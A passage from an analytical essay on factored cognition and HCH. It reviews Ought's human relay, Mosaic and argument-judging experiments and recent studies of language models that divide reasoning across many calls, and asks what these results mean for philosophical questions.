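The players could see the full problem and everyone's notes, so the experiment tested whether people can take over from each other, not whether they can do separate parts without knowing the whole. The time limit encouraged players to create self-contained tasks like the primality test, but nothing forced them to, so the results apply only indirectly to weak HCH.

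Most of the volunteers worked on only a few problems, so they had little chance to improve. Ought noticed that people usually needed several attempts to learn the game, because doing well meant making a small contribution and helping the next player rather than getting as far as possible themselves. The volunteers were also mostly strangers, who couldn't be sure that earlier players' work was free of bugs. Copies of Hugh would have an advantage because they would know how he writes notes and what he tends to leave out, but they might also all overlook the same bug.

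Ben Goldhaber, who led the project, did not find it particularly informative. The groups had found the problems hard, but he couldn't tell whether the cause was the problems, the teams or the software. On the larger question about factored cognition, he wrote, "I don't think there's much to conclude." His practical lessons were that software should let players hide details the next person doesn't need, and that anyone who splits up a problem should first decide what each part has to return. Ought had started trials with fixed teams by the end of 2018, but later set the relay aside.

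### Mosaic

Ought also built Mosaic, a web application for dividing questions into a tree of subquestions, which was much closer to HCH. Ozzie Gooen and Andrew Schreiber developed the first version in 2018. That July, Ought (2018) reported only informal trials, in which one person filled in the whole tree. That person already knew what the other nodes contained, so Ought planned trials with several people to find out how much harder the work becomes when they are isolated from each other.

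By December, Ought had run seven one-hour trials, each with seven to ten people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. In all but one, the participants answered reading questions from the SAT, an American university entrance exam, and generally had 90 seconds per node. One person needs five to ten minutes for such a question, but the tree needed at least one to two hours, so the groups finished only a few of the questions they attempted.

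Ought thought the groups could have solved many or all of the questions with more time. It tentatively concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", though the trials had probably not reached the most difficult part.

People worked frantically under the 90-second limit, which may have made the questions harder than necessary. Ought became more hopeful about limiting how much each person could read and write, for example to 400 characters. The four conflicting claims in the mere addition argument would just about fit within that limit.

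To save time, Ought also let some participants, called oracles, read everything and directly answer the subquestions that were least informative about whether decomposition works. This is reasonable if people can tell in advance which subquestions would be easy to split up. They often can when the questions are about a text, but a philosophical question that looks routine may contain the whole difficulty, as "Is it still the same ship?" did for Hugh.

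In March 2019, Ought switched from having people produce answers to having them judge answers. One reason, according to Ought's *What we do and why* (2019), was that any interesting task required an extremely large tree. In the new trials, a judge had to decide, for example, what a reviewer thought of a music album, but could read at most 650 characters. Two experts who had read the whole review offered different answers, and one was trying to deceive the judge. The judge could ask up to six questions. The experts answered each one separately, and another judge chose between their answers in the same way. This continued until a judge could choose without asking any questions.

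These trees also became very large. After more than two months, 22 people had completed 195 assignments on 42 subquestions in one tree, but its main question still had no answer. Ought then had the two experts agree on a single branch to explore, which made a tree easier to finish but left the other branches unexamined.

Ought had hoped that people would discover good ways of asking questions as they played, but many of the methods they found relied on the rules of the game or on features of album reviews. Christiano and Saunders suggested always asking the experts what procedure the judge should use, and then following it. Harth doubted that this kind of meta-question could solve the problem. Ought thought the idea was promising but not sufficient by itself, and acknowledged that it had not yet shown the method to work reliably.

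Ought seems never to have published success rates for Mosaic on either kind of task. Andreas Stuhlmüller, who ran Ought, said its early experiments were meant to get feedback on the set-up, which changed a lot from week to week. Ought's list of the project's outputs includes only one technical report on human trials, from January 2020, and it covers a later experiment on judging arguments. The Mosaic trials show that dividing a task this way can be very slow, but they don't give a reliable estimate of how often it works.

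### Knowing when to stop

Ought's *Delegating open-ended cognitive work* distinguishes closed tasks, such as winning a game of Go, from open-ended ones, such as designing a great board game. With an open-ended task, part of the work is figuring out what counts as doing it well. Ought cared most about these tasks but started with reading questions with right and wrong answers, and planned to introduce questions about what people should do later. Philosophical questions are usually open-ended, so the trials left out much of what makes philosophy difficult.

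The time people spend catching up would probably be at least as large a problem in philosophy. A programmer can use a primality test without reading how it works, because a few examples will show whether it gives the right answers. Suppose a copy of Hugh reads in the notes that his fear of being destroyed should count for little. He can't check this with a few examples, so he can either trust the previous copy or spend part of his hour going through the reasons again. If he trusts the note and it is wrong, everything he adds may depend on the mistake.

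Stuhlmüller later admitted to "a bit of a sleight of hand" in Ought's examples of decomposition. The examples showed how to split up particular questions, such as estimating a quantity, but problems far beyond a person's own ability would require general procedures for learning and reasoning with concepts, which seemed harder to get right. The relay and the Mosaic trials hardly tested such procedures, since the relay's players already knew how to program and the Mosaic participants could already read English. A philosophical tree might first have to work out which concepts to use, as Hugh's tree did when it separated identity from concern.

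People already do philosophy in a kind of relay, taking up problems from the writings of people they have never met. So written handovers can work in philosophy, but these people often spend years on a subject before adding to it. The evidence from Ought's relay experiments comes from ten-minute turns, and with longer turns participants would spend a smaller share of their time catching up.

A philosophical relay would also have no automatic checker, and as Dai noted, nothing in philosophy signals that the work is finished. On a Project Euler problem called A Scoop of Blancmange, players made 13 attempts and came within 0.00000001 of the right answer. Without the checker, they would probably have thought they had finished.

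The organisers could end a chain when several people in a row leave the answer unchanged. But in the 41-person relay, one player after another left the faulty line alone because it was too hard to find in ten minutes. Under this rule, a philosophical relay could stop because nobody had found the error in time, and its organisers would think the participants had agreed.

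## Ought's experiment on judging one step of an argument at a time

In Ought's trials with album reviews, judges had to think up their own questions, and the trees kept growing. Ought had also listed a different idea from William Saunders and Mati Roy, in which experts first write a complete argument for each answer in a standard format, and judges then check it. Saunders and four colleagues tried something similar with film reviews, and Ought published their results in January 2020 as *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*.

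This was an experiment in factored evaluation, which Ought had turned to partly because producing answers took such large trees. Ought also chose it because experts who already have good answers don't need a tree to find them, and because developers can use judgments of which answer is better to train a model that can't imitate people exactly. Philosophy already has plenty of arguments by able people, so a reliable way to check them would be useful even if trees never produced a new one.

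### Claims, quotations and rebuttals

For each trial, an expert read a review by the film critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it. The expert had to be at least 90 per cent sure whether the claim was true. One claim was that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then argued for the claim, even if it was false, using sub-claims and quotations that supported each one. A sub-claim here might be that Ebert admires the heroine's independence.

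Another expert, who had also read the review, tried to rebut each step. The rebuttals had to be quotations too. They could show that the review didn't support a claim, or that the first expert had taken a quotation out of context.

The judges never saw the review, and they judged only a single step at a time. For the top step, a judge saw the main claim, the sub-claims and the rebuttals, and estimated how likely the main claim was if all the sub-claims were true. For a lower step, a judge saw one sub-claim with the quotations for and against it. At least four people judged each step and explained their answers in writing. In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate*, a judge usually sees the whole exchange before choosing a winner.

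Ought prepared every argument in three versions. At depth 0, judges saw only the claim. At depth 1, they saw the claim with quotations for and against it. At depth 2, the argument also had sub-claims between the claim and the quotations. Ought built 51 trees and analysed the 49 that had enough judgments at every step. Of their main claims, 24 were true and 25 were false. Ought collected 2,722 judgments, including 1,552 on the 207 steps at depth 2. A depth-2 argument therefore averaged about four steps, with seven or eight judgments per step.

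### When one weak step sinks an argument

Ought needed a rule for turning several people's answers into a verdict on a step. It used a percentile and a threshold. Suppose four judges say that a claim is 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent likely to be true. The 25th percentile lies a quarter of the way along this list. The list has three gaps, so a quarter of the way is three-quarters of the first gap:

$$10 + 0.75 \times (20 - 10) = 17.5.$$

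The step passes if the threshold is 15 per cent and fails if it is 20 per cent. A low percentile gives more weight to the most sceptical judges. At the 50th percentile, the same four answers give 25 per cent, so the step passes at both thresholds.

Ought counted the main claim as true if every step of the argument passed, and as false if any step failed, however convincing the other steps were.

This rule can be too lenient, because it ignores the way doubts add up over several steps. An argument with five steps at 80 per cent each passes at any threshold below 80, though the chance that all five hold may be only about 33 per cent. *Factored Verification* (2023), a later method for finding unsupported statements in AI-written summaries of research papers, uses multiplication instead. It splits a summary into n claims and scores the whole summary as

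$$P_{\text{summary}} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P_{\text{claim}_i}.$$

Multiplication would often suit philosophical arguments better, since many have several premises that are each plausible but far from certain.

The rule can also be too strict. Someone may give four separate reasons for thinking that animals can suffer, any two of which would be enough. If one of the reasons is bad, the conclusion still has good support, but under Ought's rule the whole argument fails. An argument can fail even when its conclusion is true. Ought's experts could usually find good evidence for a true claim in the review, but in philosophy, people often believe true things for bad reasons.

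### How often the judges were right

Ought was most concerned to avoid accepting false claims. It therefore looked for the percentile and threshold that accepted the most true claims while keeping precision above 80 per cent. Precision is the share of accepted claims that are true, recall is the share of true claims that pass, and accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct. The search gave these results:

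| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 72 | 30 | 1 |
| Threshold (per cent) | 59 | 69 | 23 |
| True claims accepted | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| True claims rejected | 23 | 16 | 14 |
| False claims accepted | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| False claims rejected | 26 | 24 | 24 |
| Recall | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

The counts for depths 0 and 1 cover all 51 trees, while those for depth 2 cover 49. At depth 2, 11 claims passed and 10 of them were true, so precision was 10/11, or 0.91. There were 24 true claims, so recall was 10/24, or 0.42. The verdict was correct for 10 true and 24 false claims, so accuracy was 34/49, or 0.69. Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 0.51.

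The judges couldn't have got these results from the claims alone. At depth 0, their median estimate was 50 per cent for both true and false claims. When they had to choose between true and false, they were right about 20 of the 51 claims.

Ought also looked at the weakest step in each depth-2 argument, using the 25th percentile of the judges' answers. This step got less than 25 per cent in 9 of the 25 arguments for false claims, but in only one of the 24 arguments for true claims. So the judges sometimes found the weak point in a bad argument without seeing the rest of it. In the other 16 arguments for false claims, though, they rated no step that low.

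### Settings chosen after the fact

Ought chose the percentile and threshold after seeing the data. It had set a threshold beforehand, based on earlier work, but decided that the experiment had changed too much for the threshold to be useful. The depth-0 results show how much better a method can look when its settings are chosen afterward. The judges had no evidence and were guessing, yet searching over settings still gave perfect precision, because the only two claims that passed happened to be true.

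Other settings at depth 2 gave much worse results. With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50 per cent, precision fell to 0.60 and accuracy to 0.59. With the 50th percentile and a threshold of 75 per cent, accuracy was 0.55, the same as for the bare claims, and recall was only 0.25. The precision of 0.91 is also based on just 11 accepted claims, and accepting one more false claim would have lowered it to 0.83.

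The best depth-2 setting used the 1st percentile, which is close to the lowest answer any judge gave. The average depth-2 tree had about 32 judgments, and a single one well below 23 per cent was enough to sink it. Suppose the judges of a sound argument each have a 2.7 per cent chance of giving such an answer, independently of each other. The argument then passes with probability

$$0.973^{32} \approx 0.42,$$

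which is the recall Ought found. If low answers are instead 9.6 per cent likely, as they might be for a bad argument, it fails 96 per cent of the time, again as in the experiment. So the whole result could come from a difference between roughly 3 and 10 low answers in every 100.

The judges also disagreed widely about the same steps. They tended to believe what they read, so most average answers were above 50 per cent even for false claims. Some true claims looked obviously true to everyone, but no false claim looked obviously false to everyone. Averaging their answers would therefore have let more false claims through.

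The study did not show that depth 2 worked better than depth 1. Verdicts were correct for 34 of 49 trees at depth 2 and 33 of 51 at depth 1, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Judges at the top step of depth-2 trees could also read more, with up to 400 characters of sub-claims and 200 of rebuttals, while depth-1 judges saw 200 characters of quotations and 200 of rebuttals. This is disappointing for HCH, because the argument for it depends on adding levels. If an extra level doesn't help with a one-page review, the case for very deep trees has to rely on theory.

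Ought listed other limitations. Its own staff wrote the claims, knew the experiment's purpose and were told to choose claims that suited depth-2 trees. Some participants judged several steps from the same tree, so they may have known more than they should have. Ought tried to avoid this and dropped judgments from people who said that earlier steps had influenced them. Evans (2020), one of the researchers, announced the study in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. Dai commented that the results did not seem very conclusive and asked whether any others had followed.

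### Missing evidence

The errors are more informative for philosophy than the success rates. Ought examined the errors at the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50 per cent. It listed 12 true claims that had failed and nine false claims that had passed, although its precision figure implies that only eight false claims passed.

In eight of the nine false positives, judges had overlooked the absence of key evidence. Steps that were too complicated played a part in eight as well, and both problems occurred together in seven. One of these claims was that a reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had reached the whole world despite a ban on the film in China. It had four sub-claims:

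1. The reviewer emphasises what the film says politically about how to interpret Chinese history.
2. The reviewer emphasises its criticism of Chinese Communism.
3. The reviewer describes the political controversy around its reception.
4. The reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.

The sub-claims seem to add up to the main claim, but they don't include the claim that the reviewer was glad about the spread of the *political statement*. The reviewer was excited by the film's artistic treatment of history. Similarly, someone can be glad that a restaurant has reopened, and know that it is expensive, without being glad that an expensive restaurant has reopened.

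The top judge missed this despite seeing the main claim and all four sub-claims, so separating the steps didn't directly cause the mistake. Anyone reading the whole argument could have made it. The expert who wrote the rebuttals couldn't point it out either, because there is no sentence to quote for something a review doesn't say.

The same mistake is easy to make in philosophy. Suppose a copy of Hugh has to decide whether a larger population would be good, given the sub-claims "It is good when people are happy" and "A larger population would contain more happy people". He may say that the conclusion follows, even though people who accept the first sub-claim often mean that whoever exists should be happy, and have no view on whether there should be more people. The argument needs another premise, and a judge who reads quickly may supply it without noticing.

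Dividing the step further and checking each part of the main claim would not have worked for the film, because every part has support and only the combination is wrong. The reviewer was excited, the film did make a political statement, it was spreading, and China had banned it.

Dey and Collomosse (2026), in *The Warrant Gap*, found a similar problem when language models checked factual claims. They had small models look separately for evidence about who, what, when, where, why and how. In the worst case, this lowered accuracy by 27.6 percentage points compared with asking directly. In the cases where splitting had done harm, checking the evidence again against the full claim recovered on average about half of the lost accuracy. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reports that splitting claims can help a lot when every sub-claim has its own evidence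 and a reliable verdict, but can do harm otherwise. Each sub-claim about the Chinese film could have had good evidence, and the main claim would still have been false. Somebody has to check that the sub-claims together support the main claim, and that check can't be broken into much smaller steps.

Another remedy is to let the objecting expert write a sentence of their own, such as "Nothing here shows that the reviewer was glad about the politics". The judge could then check a definite statement instead of having to notice a gap. Evidence from language models suggests that this could help. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tested whether models could tell what someone had removed from a text. They did poorly, but improved substantially when markers showed where passages were missing.

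In a real argument, nobody knows in advance where to put the markers. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied this harder case in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, using AI-written notes of medical consultations. They compared notes containing a single fault with the same notes without it. Eight kinds of model judge scored the faulty note lower in 79 to 94 per cent of cases when the fault was something added or altered, but in only 50 to 63 per cent when it was something left out. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

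Detection improved when a model first listed the facts in the consultation and then looked for each in the note, but even the better version caught only 37 per cent of the notes with omissions. Fox and colleagues also cite a study in which doctors caught omissions about as often as other errors. So people are not always bad at noticing omissions, and Ought's judges may have done badly partly because they did not have the review to compare the argument with.

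### Meaning spread across a text

Other mistakes happened because the judge saw too little of the review. One false claim was that a film features "a group of high-school activists". The expert supported it with quotations in which the reviewer calls the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and describes "slumming brats". A judge who reads only these words may well picture teenagers. The reviewer meant immature adults in their twenties. Various remarks elsewhere in the review suggest this, including one that an activist is a college graduate, but Ought found it hard to condense them into a short quotation.

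Let S be the claim, q the quotation and t the full review. Ought described claims of this kind by

$$P(S \mid q) > 0.6, \qquad P(S \mid q, t) < 0.1.$$

Given only the quotation, the judge is right to find the claim likely, but would reject it after reading the review. In some cases, a rebuttal of 300 characters instead of 200 would have been enough. In others, the relevant evidence was scattered over a review of about 5,000 characters. Unlike the mistake about the Chinese film, this one would happen however careful the judge was, unless the judge became suspicious of every quotation.

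True claims also failed when the evidence for them was spread across several sentences. One review describes how a woman called Ruth puts up with an old racist at the nursing home where she works, a driver whose truck belches smoke and a stranger who spoils the plot of her book, then snaps when burglars break into her home. No single sentence gives much evidence of how good the film is, but Ought thought the paragraph as a whole was clearly positive. A review may also show that a film is avant-garde by describing its scenes over two paragraphs, without using the word.

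Philosophers sometimes persuade this way too. A detailed description of a life barely worth living may convince Hugh that no number of such lives could make up for the loss of a few excellent ones, even though no sentence in it gives a reason. If each copy of Hugh sees only one sentence, every copy may correctly report that its sentence proves nothing. Whether this is a fault depends on whether the description helped Hugh understand such lives or only made him sad. A judge who sees the whole description can be moved for either reason, so showing more text doesn't settle which it was.

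### Repairs and the limits of small trees

Ought thought many of the errors could be fixed. Besides written objections, it suggested clearer instructions and more practice for judges, simpler steps, and having several people review each claim and argument. Mistakes by the experts who built the trees contributed substantially to eight of the 12 false negatives. For example, some sub-claims were more specific than necessary, so judges rightly doubted them even though the main claim was true.

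Ought suspected that small trees were fundamentally limited in handling indirect evidence, as in the review about Ruth. It expected larger trees to do better because they would leave room to discuss such nuances. Ought said it hadn't tried any of these remedies.

Larger trees have a cost of their own under a rule that lets one weak step sink the argument. At the best depth-2 setting, 10 of 24 true claims passed. A tree with five times as many steps is like five of these trees joined together. If true claims survived each fifth at the same rate, independently, the chance that one survived the whole tree would be

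$$\left(\tfrac{10}{24}\right)^5 \approx 0.013,$$

or about one in 80. Ought could avoid this by choosing a more forgiving percentile or threshold, but at depth 2 the more forgiving settings it reported let in many more false claims. Simpler steps would help only if judges made far fewer mistakes on them, as people probably would with arithmetic, which Ought suggested as an easier starting point. The gain is less certain for steps like "Is A+ better than A?", which is already short and still divides philosophers.

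### From film reviews to philosophical arguments

Ought's experts could settle whether a claim was true by reading a page. Even so, Ought later found that three of the nine false positives involved claims that weren't necessarily false, and five of the 12 false negatives involved claims whose truth was ambiguous. The supposedly correct answer was therefore open to doubt in eight of the 21 apparent errors. Such disputes would be far more common with claims about personal identity or the value of future lives.

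Ought also needed the correct answers to choose its settings. The same judgments from the same people gave a precision of 0.91 with one pair of numbers and 0.60 with another, and Ought could tell which pair was better only because the experts knew the reviews. Nobody could compare settings this way in philosophy. Using settings chosen on film reviews for philosophical arguments would assume that a doubtful answer means the same in both. A judge who gives 20 per cent to a claim about a review has probably spotted something wrong, but a judge might give 20 per cent to a moral premise simply because they belong to a different school.

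The mix of true and false claims matters as well. Half of Ought's claims were true, but philosophers often defend many theories of which at most one can be right. Suppose there are ten incompatible theories, one of them is true, and each has one argument in its favour. At the depth-2 rates, the argument for the true theory passes with probability 10/24, or about 0.42. The nine others each pass with probability 1/25, so on average 0.36 of them pass. On average, only

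$$\frac{0.42}{0.42 + 0.36} \approx 0.54$$

of the accepted arguments would then have true conclusions, instead of 91 per cent. This is a rough figure, since the rate of 1/25 comes from a single false claim that got through.

Philosophical arguments may be easier to judge in some ways than the arguments in Ought's experiment. Their premises are usually stated, and a judge deciding whether a conclusion follows doesn't have to guess what a critic meant by "brats". Objections can be counterexamples, such as the stopped clock case about knowledge, which a judge can follow without having read the rest of the debate. Rebuttals in Ought's experiment had to be short quotations from someone else's text, a severe restriction that philosophers would be unlikely to accept.

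On the other hand, a larger tree could in principle cover every sentence of a 5,000-character review, including the remark about the college graduate, but there is no comparable list of everything that might change Hugh's mind about a moral premise. A copy of Hugh who approves the premise may be missing the decisive consideration, as the judge who read about the rich kids was, because nobody thought to send him the part of Hugh's thinking that contains it.

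Using copies of Hugh would also weaken the rule that worked best in the experiment. That rule relied on disagreement, because among seven or eight different people there was often one who distrusted a bad step. Eight copies of Hugh would all be about equally sceptical. Ought saw the wide disagreement among its judges as a weakness of the method. It did make the verdicts less consistent, but it may also have helped the judges catch false claims.

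## Experiments in which language models split up the reasoning

A researcher can call the same language model a thousand times and choose how little of the problem each call sees. The calls are much like Hugh's imaginary copies, since they all have the same abilities and blind spots. To test whether dividing the problem helped, the researcher can also give all of it to a single call and compare the results. Ought never properly made this comparison with people.

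In 2018, Christiano and colleagues had a hand-written program divide their algorithmic tasks. Later experiments used ordinary text. In 2021, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI summarised books recursively, and Reppert and colleagues at Ought worked on questions about scientific papers in *Iterated Decomposition* (2023).

In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), Radhakrishnan and colleagues let a model decide how to divide a question. The model wrote a list of subquestions, some of which referred to the answers to others. It answered the ones that could stand alone, copied those answers into the remaining questions, and repeated this until it could answer the original question. Reasoning is faithful if the written steps are the ones that led to the answer. The researchers expected a model to ignore its earlier steps less often if later questions quoted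 them, and they reported that faithfulness improved.

### A model that chooses its own division

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, gave a model much more freedom to decide how to divide a task. One of their tests, called OOLONG, contains a long list of questions such as "What is one of the languages of the Sioux?" Each belongs to a category (this one to "entity"), and the model may have to say whether one category is more common than another. The list has about 131,000 tokens, which are words or parts of words, and nearly every line affects the answer. Their system could handle it like this:

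1. A program stores the list as a variable. It tells the model only how long the list is, how it begins and how to read parts of it.
2. The model writes code to print a few lines, and the program returns the beginning of whatever the code prints.
3. The model writes a loop that cuts the list into batches and sends each batch to a helper, with an instruction to label the questions.
4. The program runs the loop, stores the helpers' labels and counts them.
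5. The model looks at the result and writes more code if something seems wrong.
6. When it is satisfied, it puts its answer into a variable called Final, which ends the run.

The helpers work independently, and none needs to be told why it is labelling questions. If the system allows more than one level of helpers, each helper can divide its own batch in the same way. The model at the top never has to read the whole list, much as a person under Saunders's low-bandwidth oversight passes on long material without looking at it.

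GPT-5 alone scored 44.0 out of 100 on this test, compared with 36.0 when it could write code but had no helpers, and 56.0 with one level of helpers. A harder version of the test requires the model to consider nearly every pair of entries. On this version, GPT-5 scored 0.1 alone, 43.9 with code but no helpers, and 58.0, 65.5 and 76.0 with one, two and three levels of helpers. These results are more encouraging for deep trees than Ought's film reviews, which showed no clear benefit from an extra level, but the harder version has only 20 questions. Zhang and colleagues compared the systems by cost in dollars rather than at equal computation. Three levels of helpers cost about two and a half times as much per question as GPT-5 alone.

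Whether extra levels helped also depended on the model. Qwen3-Coder, an open model, scored 48.0 on the original test with one level of helpers but only 26.0 with two. It often made mistakes in its code, and with more levels its helpers made them too.

A model that works this way could easily compare every pair of claims in a philosophical position, but it would miss a conflict that involves four claims at once, like the one in the mere addition argument, unless somebody knew to compare larger groups of claims.

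Zhang and colleagues came closer to this difficulty in another test, which uses long problems made of subproblems that depend on each other. They ran GPT-5.2 alone, with helpers, and with helpers plus hints about how to divide the problem. It solved these percentages:

| | Alone | With helpers | With helpers and hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 26.0 | 5.6 | 32.0 |
| Chemistry | 37.0 | 50.0 | 52.0 |
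| Computer science | 40.4 | 11.0 | 46.0 |
| Logic | 53.6 | 86.7 | 99.0 |
| Chess | 36.6 | 93.0 | 99.0 |
| Overall | 38.7 | 50.6 | 65.6 |

In maths and computer science, GPT-5.2 did far worse when it divided the problems in its own way than when it didn't divide them. In logic and chess its own division worked very well, though some of the gain may come from being able to run code. The induction for HCH assumes that good helpers are enough. GPT-5.2 had helpers both with and without the hints, but it solved nearly six times as many maths problems with the hints.

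*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) repeated part of the experiment with two other models, using only 20 questions per test. On OOLONG, Kimi K2 scored 86.6 without helpers, 60.0 with one level of helpers and 55.0 with two. DeepSeek v3.2 scored 0 without helpers and 42.1 with one level, but the zero is misleading because the model found answers but failed to write them in the required format.

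On a much easier test, which only required finding a number in a long text, DeepSeek scored 100 per cent alone but 70 per cent with two levels, and its average time rose from 3.6 seconds to 344.5. When one question asked for the "special magic numbers" in the text, DeepSeek replied with 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, the magic numbers of nuclear physics. A helper had probably received the question without the text and answered from general knowledge.

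### A million correct steps

When people decide how to divide a task, splitting can work on a very large scale. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. They didn't run an undivided version themselves, but cited earlier work in which models that wrote out the whole solution managed five or six discs (at most 63 moves) but failed almost completely with more.

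Their system made a separate call for each move. Each call received the strategy for the whole puzzle, the previous move and the current position of the discs, and returned one move and the new position. The system threw away replies that were too long or had the wrong format, because these often came from confused reasoning. For each move, it kept collecting replies until one answer had k more votes than any other.

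Suppose each call is right with probability p, and every wrong call gives the same wrong reply, which is the worst case. The chance of getting all s moves right is then

$$\left(1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k\right)^{-s}.$$

If calls get one move in 1,000 wrong and the first reply always counts (k = 1), a perfect solution of all 1,048,575 moves is practically impossible. With k = 3, the probability of a perfect solution is about 99.9 per cent. If calls get one move in 100 wrong, the probability is only about 34 per cent with k = 3, but 99 per cent with k = 4. GPT-4.1-mini, a small and cheap model, made every move correctly with k = 3.

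The steps have to be very small because votes add up only when whole replies match. If a model makes one mistake per 1,000 moves, a single call that had to make 10,000 moves would get them all right about once in 22,000 attempts.

Meyerson and colleagues distinguish insight, which produces a plan, from execution, which carries it out. They gave the model the plan in every call, so they tested only execution. The puzzle resembles one of Metcalfe and Wiebe's non-insight problems and, though difficult, is very different from philosophical reasoning.

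The method also works only if the right reply is the most common one. Meyerson and colleagues could check this because they knew the correct moves. In two runs on the same 10,000 moves, the model never got the same move wrong both times. Nobody could check this for a step like "Is A+ better than A?", where most replies might reflect the same mistaken intuition.

A preliminary extension to long multiplication also used model calls to propose ways to divide the task and vote on them. Meyerson and colleagues found the results promising but left open which important problems have no workable division, or have one that no one could find.

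### What the next call doesn't see

Suppose a model has to solve this problem: "Anna has three times as many apples as Ben, and together they have 24. How many does Anna have?" The first call lists the numbers and the question: "3, 24, Anna's apples". The next call receives only this list. It may multiply and get 72, or divide and get 8, but the list doesn't contain enough information to work out the correct answer, 18.

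In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured how much models lose in this way. They wrote sequences of three or four model calls for mathematical problems with known answers. In the strict version, each call after the first received only the previous call's output. The other version used the same instructions but also gave every call the original problem. Radhakrishnan and colleagues had changed both the number of calls and the information each received, so their comparison couldn't separate the two effects.

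Gemma-3-12B, a small open model, lost the most accuracy. It solved 79.5 per cent of the problems in a single call, 55.5 per cent when every call saw the problem, and 15.0 per cent in the strict version. The newer gemma-4-12B solved 86.5 per cent in a single call but only 45.0 per cent in the strict version. On these problems, 17 of 20 models showed a loss too large to be chance. When Bu and colleagues replaced the words of the problem with blanks and kept its layout, the models they tested recovered none of the lost accuracy, and showing half of the problem recovered almost none.

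In the worst sequences, the first call had to list "the numerical quantities given and exactly what is asked". When it also had to list "every relationship stated between them", the loss for gemma-3-12B in a three-call sequence fell from 36.5 points to 7.0. All nine models in this test improved. The list for the apple problem would then include the facts that Anna has three times as many apples as Ben and that they have 24 in total.

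Bu and colleagues also tested which call should see the problem again if only one can. They built sequences in which only the handover between the second and third calls lost information. For gemma-3-12B, showing the problem to the third call, which read the handover, recovered 23.5 of the 25.0 points of accuracy that full access would have recovered. Showing it to the second call, which wrote the handover, reduced accuracy by 2.5 points.

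The strict version is more restrictive than HCH because the final call never sees the question it answers. Hugh can see his own question while he combines the replies, and he can ask for missing information. A prompt in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) follows Hugh's arrangement. It instructs a model to break a question about the future into at most five subquestions for colleagues who don't know the main question. The final forecaster sees both the main question and the colleagues' forecasts.

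Even so, information also gets lost as it passes down a tree. The copy of Hugh who judged the rebuilt ship might have passed on his remark about convention if he had seen the question about copying people. Showing every copy the original question would easily fix this, but the copies would then no longer be working without knowledge of the whole.

Even with full access to the problem, the sequence still scored 24 points lower than a single call for gemma-3-12B. Bu and colleagues didn't equalise total computation, so the remaining gap may be partly due to differences in how much the model could think in each version.

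### Equal amounts of thinking

A system of several calls usually uses more computation than one call, and it can look better for that reason alone. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave both the same limit on thinking tokens. Their questions, such as where the director of a certain film was born, required linking several facts. Another model compared each reply with the known answer.

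In two of the systems, a planning call divided the question into parts, which went either to a series of calls that passed messages forward or to calls that worked independently. In three other systems, several calls considered the whole question, and a final call combined their replies or chose between them. One of these was a debate, in which two calls answered the question and then criticised each other's answers.

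With a limit of 1,000 tokens, a single call answered 41.8 per cent of questions correctly, averaged across four models and two sets of questions. The series scored 37.9 per cent, the independent parts 36.9 and the debate 38.8. With 10,000 tokens, the single call scored 42.6 per cent, and the three systems in which calls considered the whole question nearly matched it, scoring between 42.0 and 42.3. The two systems that divided the question scored 38.7 and 39.9. So when the models had enough tokens to reason, using several calls did little harm, but dividing the question still lowered accuracy.

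The single call and the series had equal token limits, but Tran and Kiela report that the single call used much less of its allowance, which makes its results more impressive. With only 100 tokens, the series did better, by 36.4 per cent to 29.0, though the models hardly reasoned at all at that limit.

Tran and Kiela looked more closely at 1,175 attempts by Gemini 2.5 Flash. Only the single call was right in 124 of them, and only the series was right in 72. In those 72, the series had considered about twice as many people, places and other candidates as the single call. But the series also tended to drift from the question, and it sometimes found the right answer but left it out of its final reply.

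Dividing the question did help when the text was badly damaged. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70 per cent of the tokens with random ones, the series of calls did clearly better than the single call. With 30 per cent replaced, the single call still did better. Random tokens may be easier to filter out in stages.

Their general argument for a single call uses information theory. Let Y be the right answer, C everything the single call can see, and M the messages that separate calls pass on. The messages are made from C, so they can't carry more information about Y:

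$$I(Y; C) \ge I(Y; M).$$

Here I measures how much an ideal reasoner could learn about one thing from another. An ideal reasoner with C could write the same messages and then use them as the divided system does.

This is correct, but it matters little when the hard part is thinking rather than getting information. The axioms of arithmetic already settle whether one of Ramanujan's theorems is true, but few people could prove it from them. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) and *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) both study models that can open a fresh context for a subproblem, solve it there and bring back only the answer. The first paper shows that if the context can grow only as a fixed power of the size of the problem, a model without such calls can solve only problems that take polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps also grows as a fixed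 power. With deep enough recursion, it can solve any problem that takes exponential time. A small fixed number of levels doesn't give this advantage.

The theorem is encouraging for deep trees, but it shows only that suitable procedures exist. GPT-5.2's results in maths suggest how hard it can be to find one.

### Known divisions and known answers

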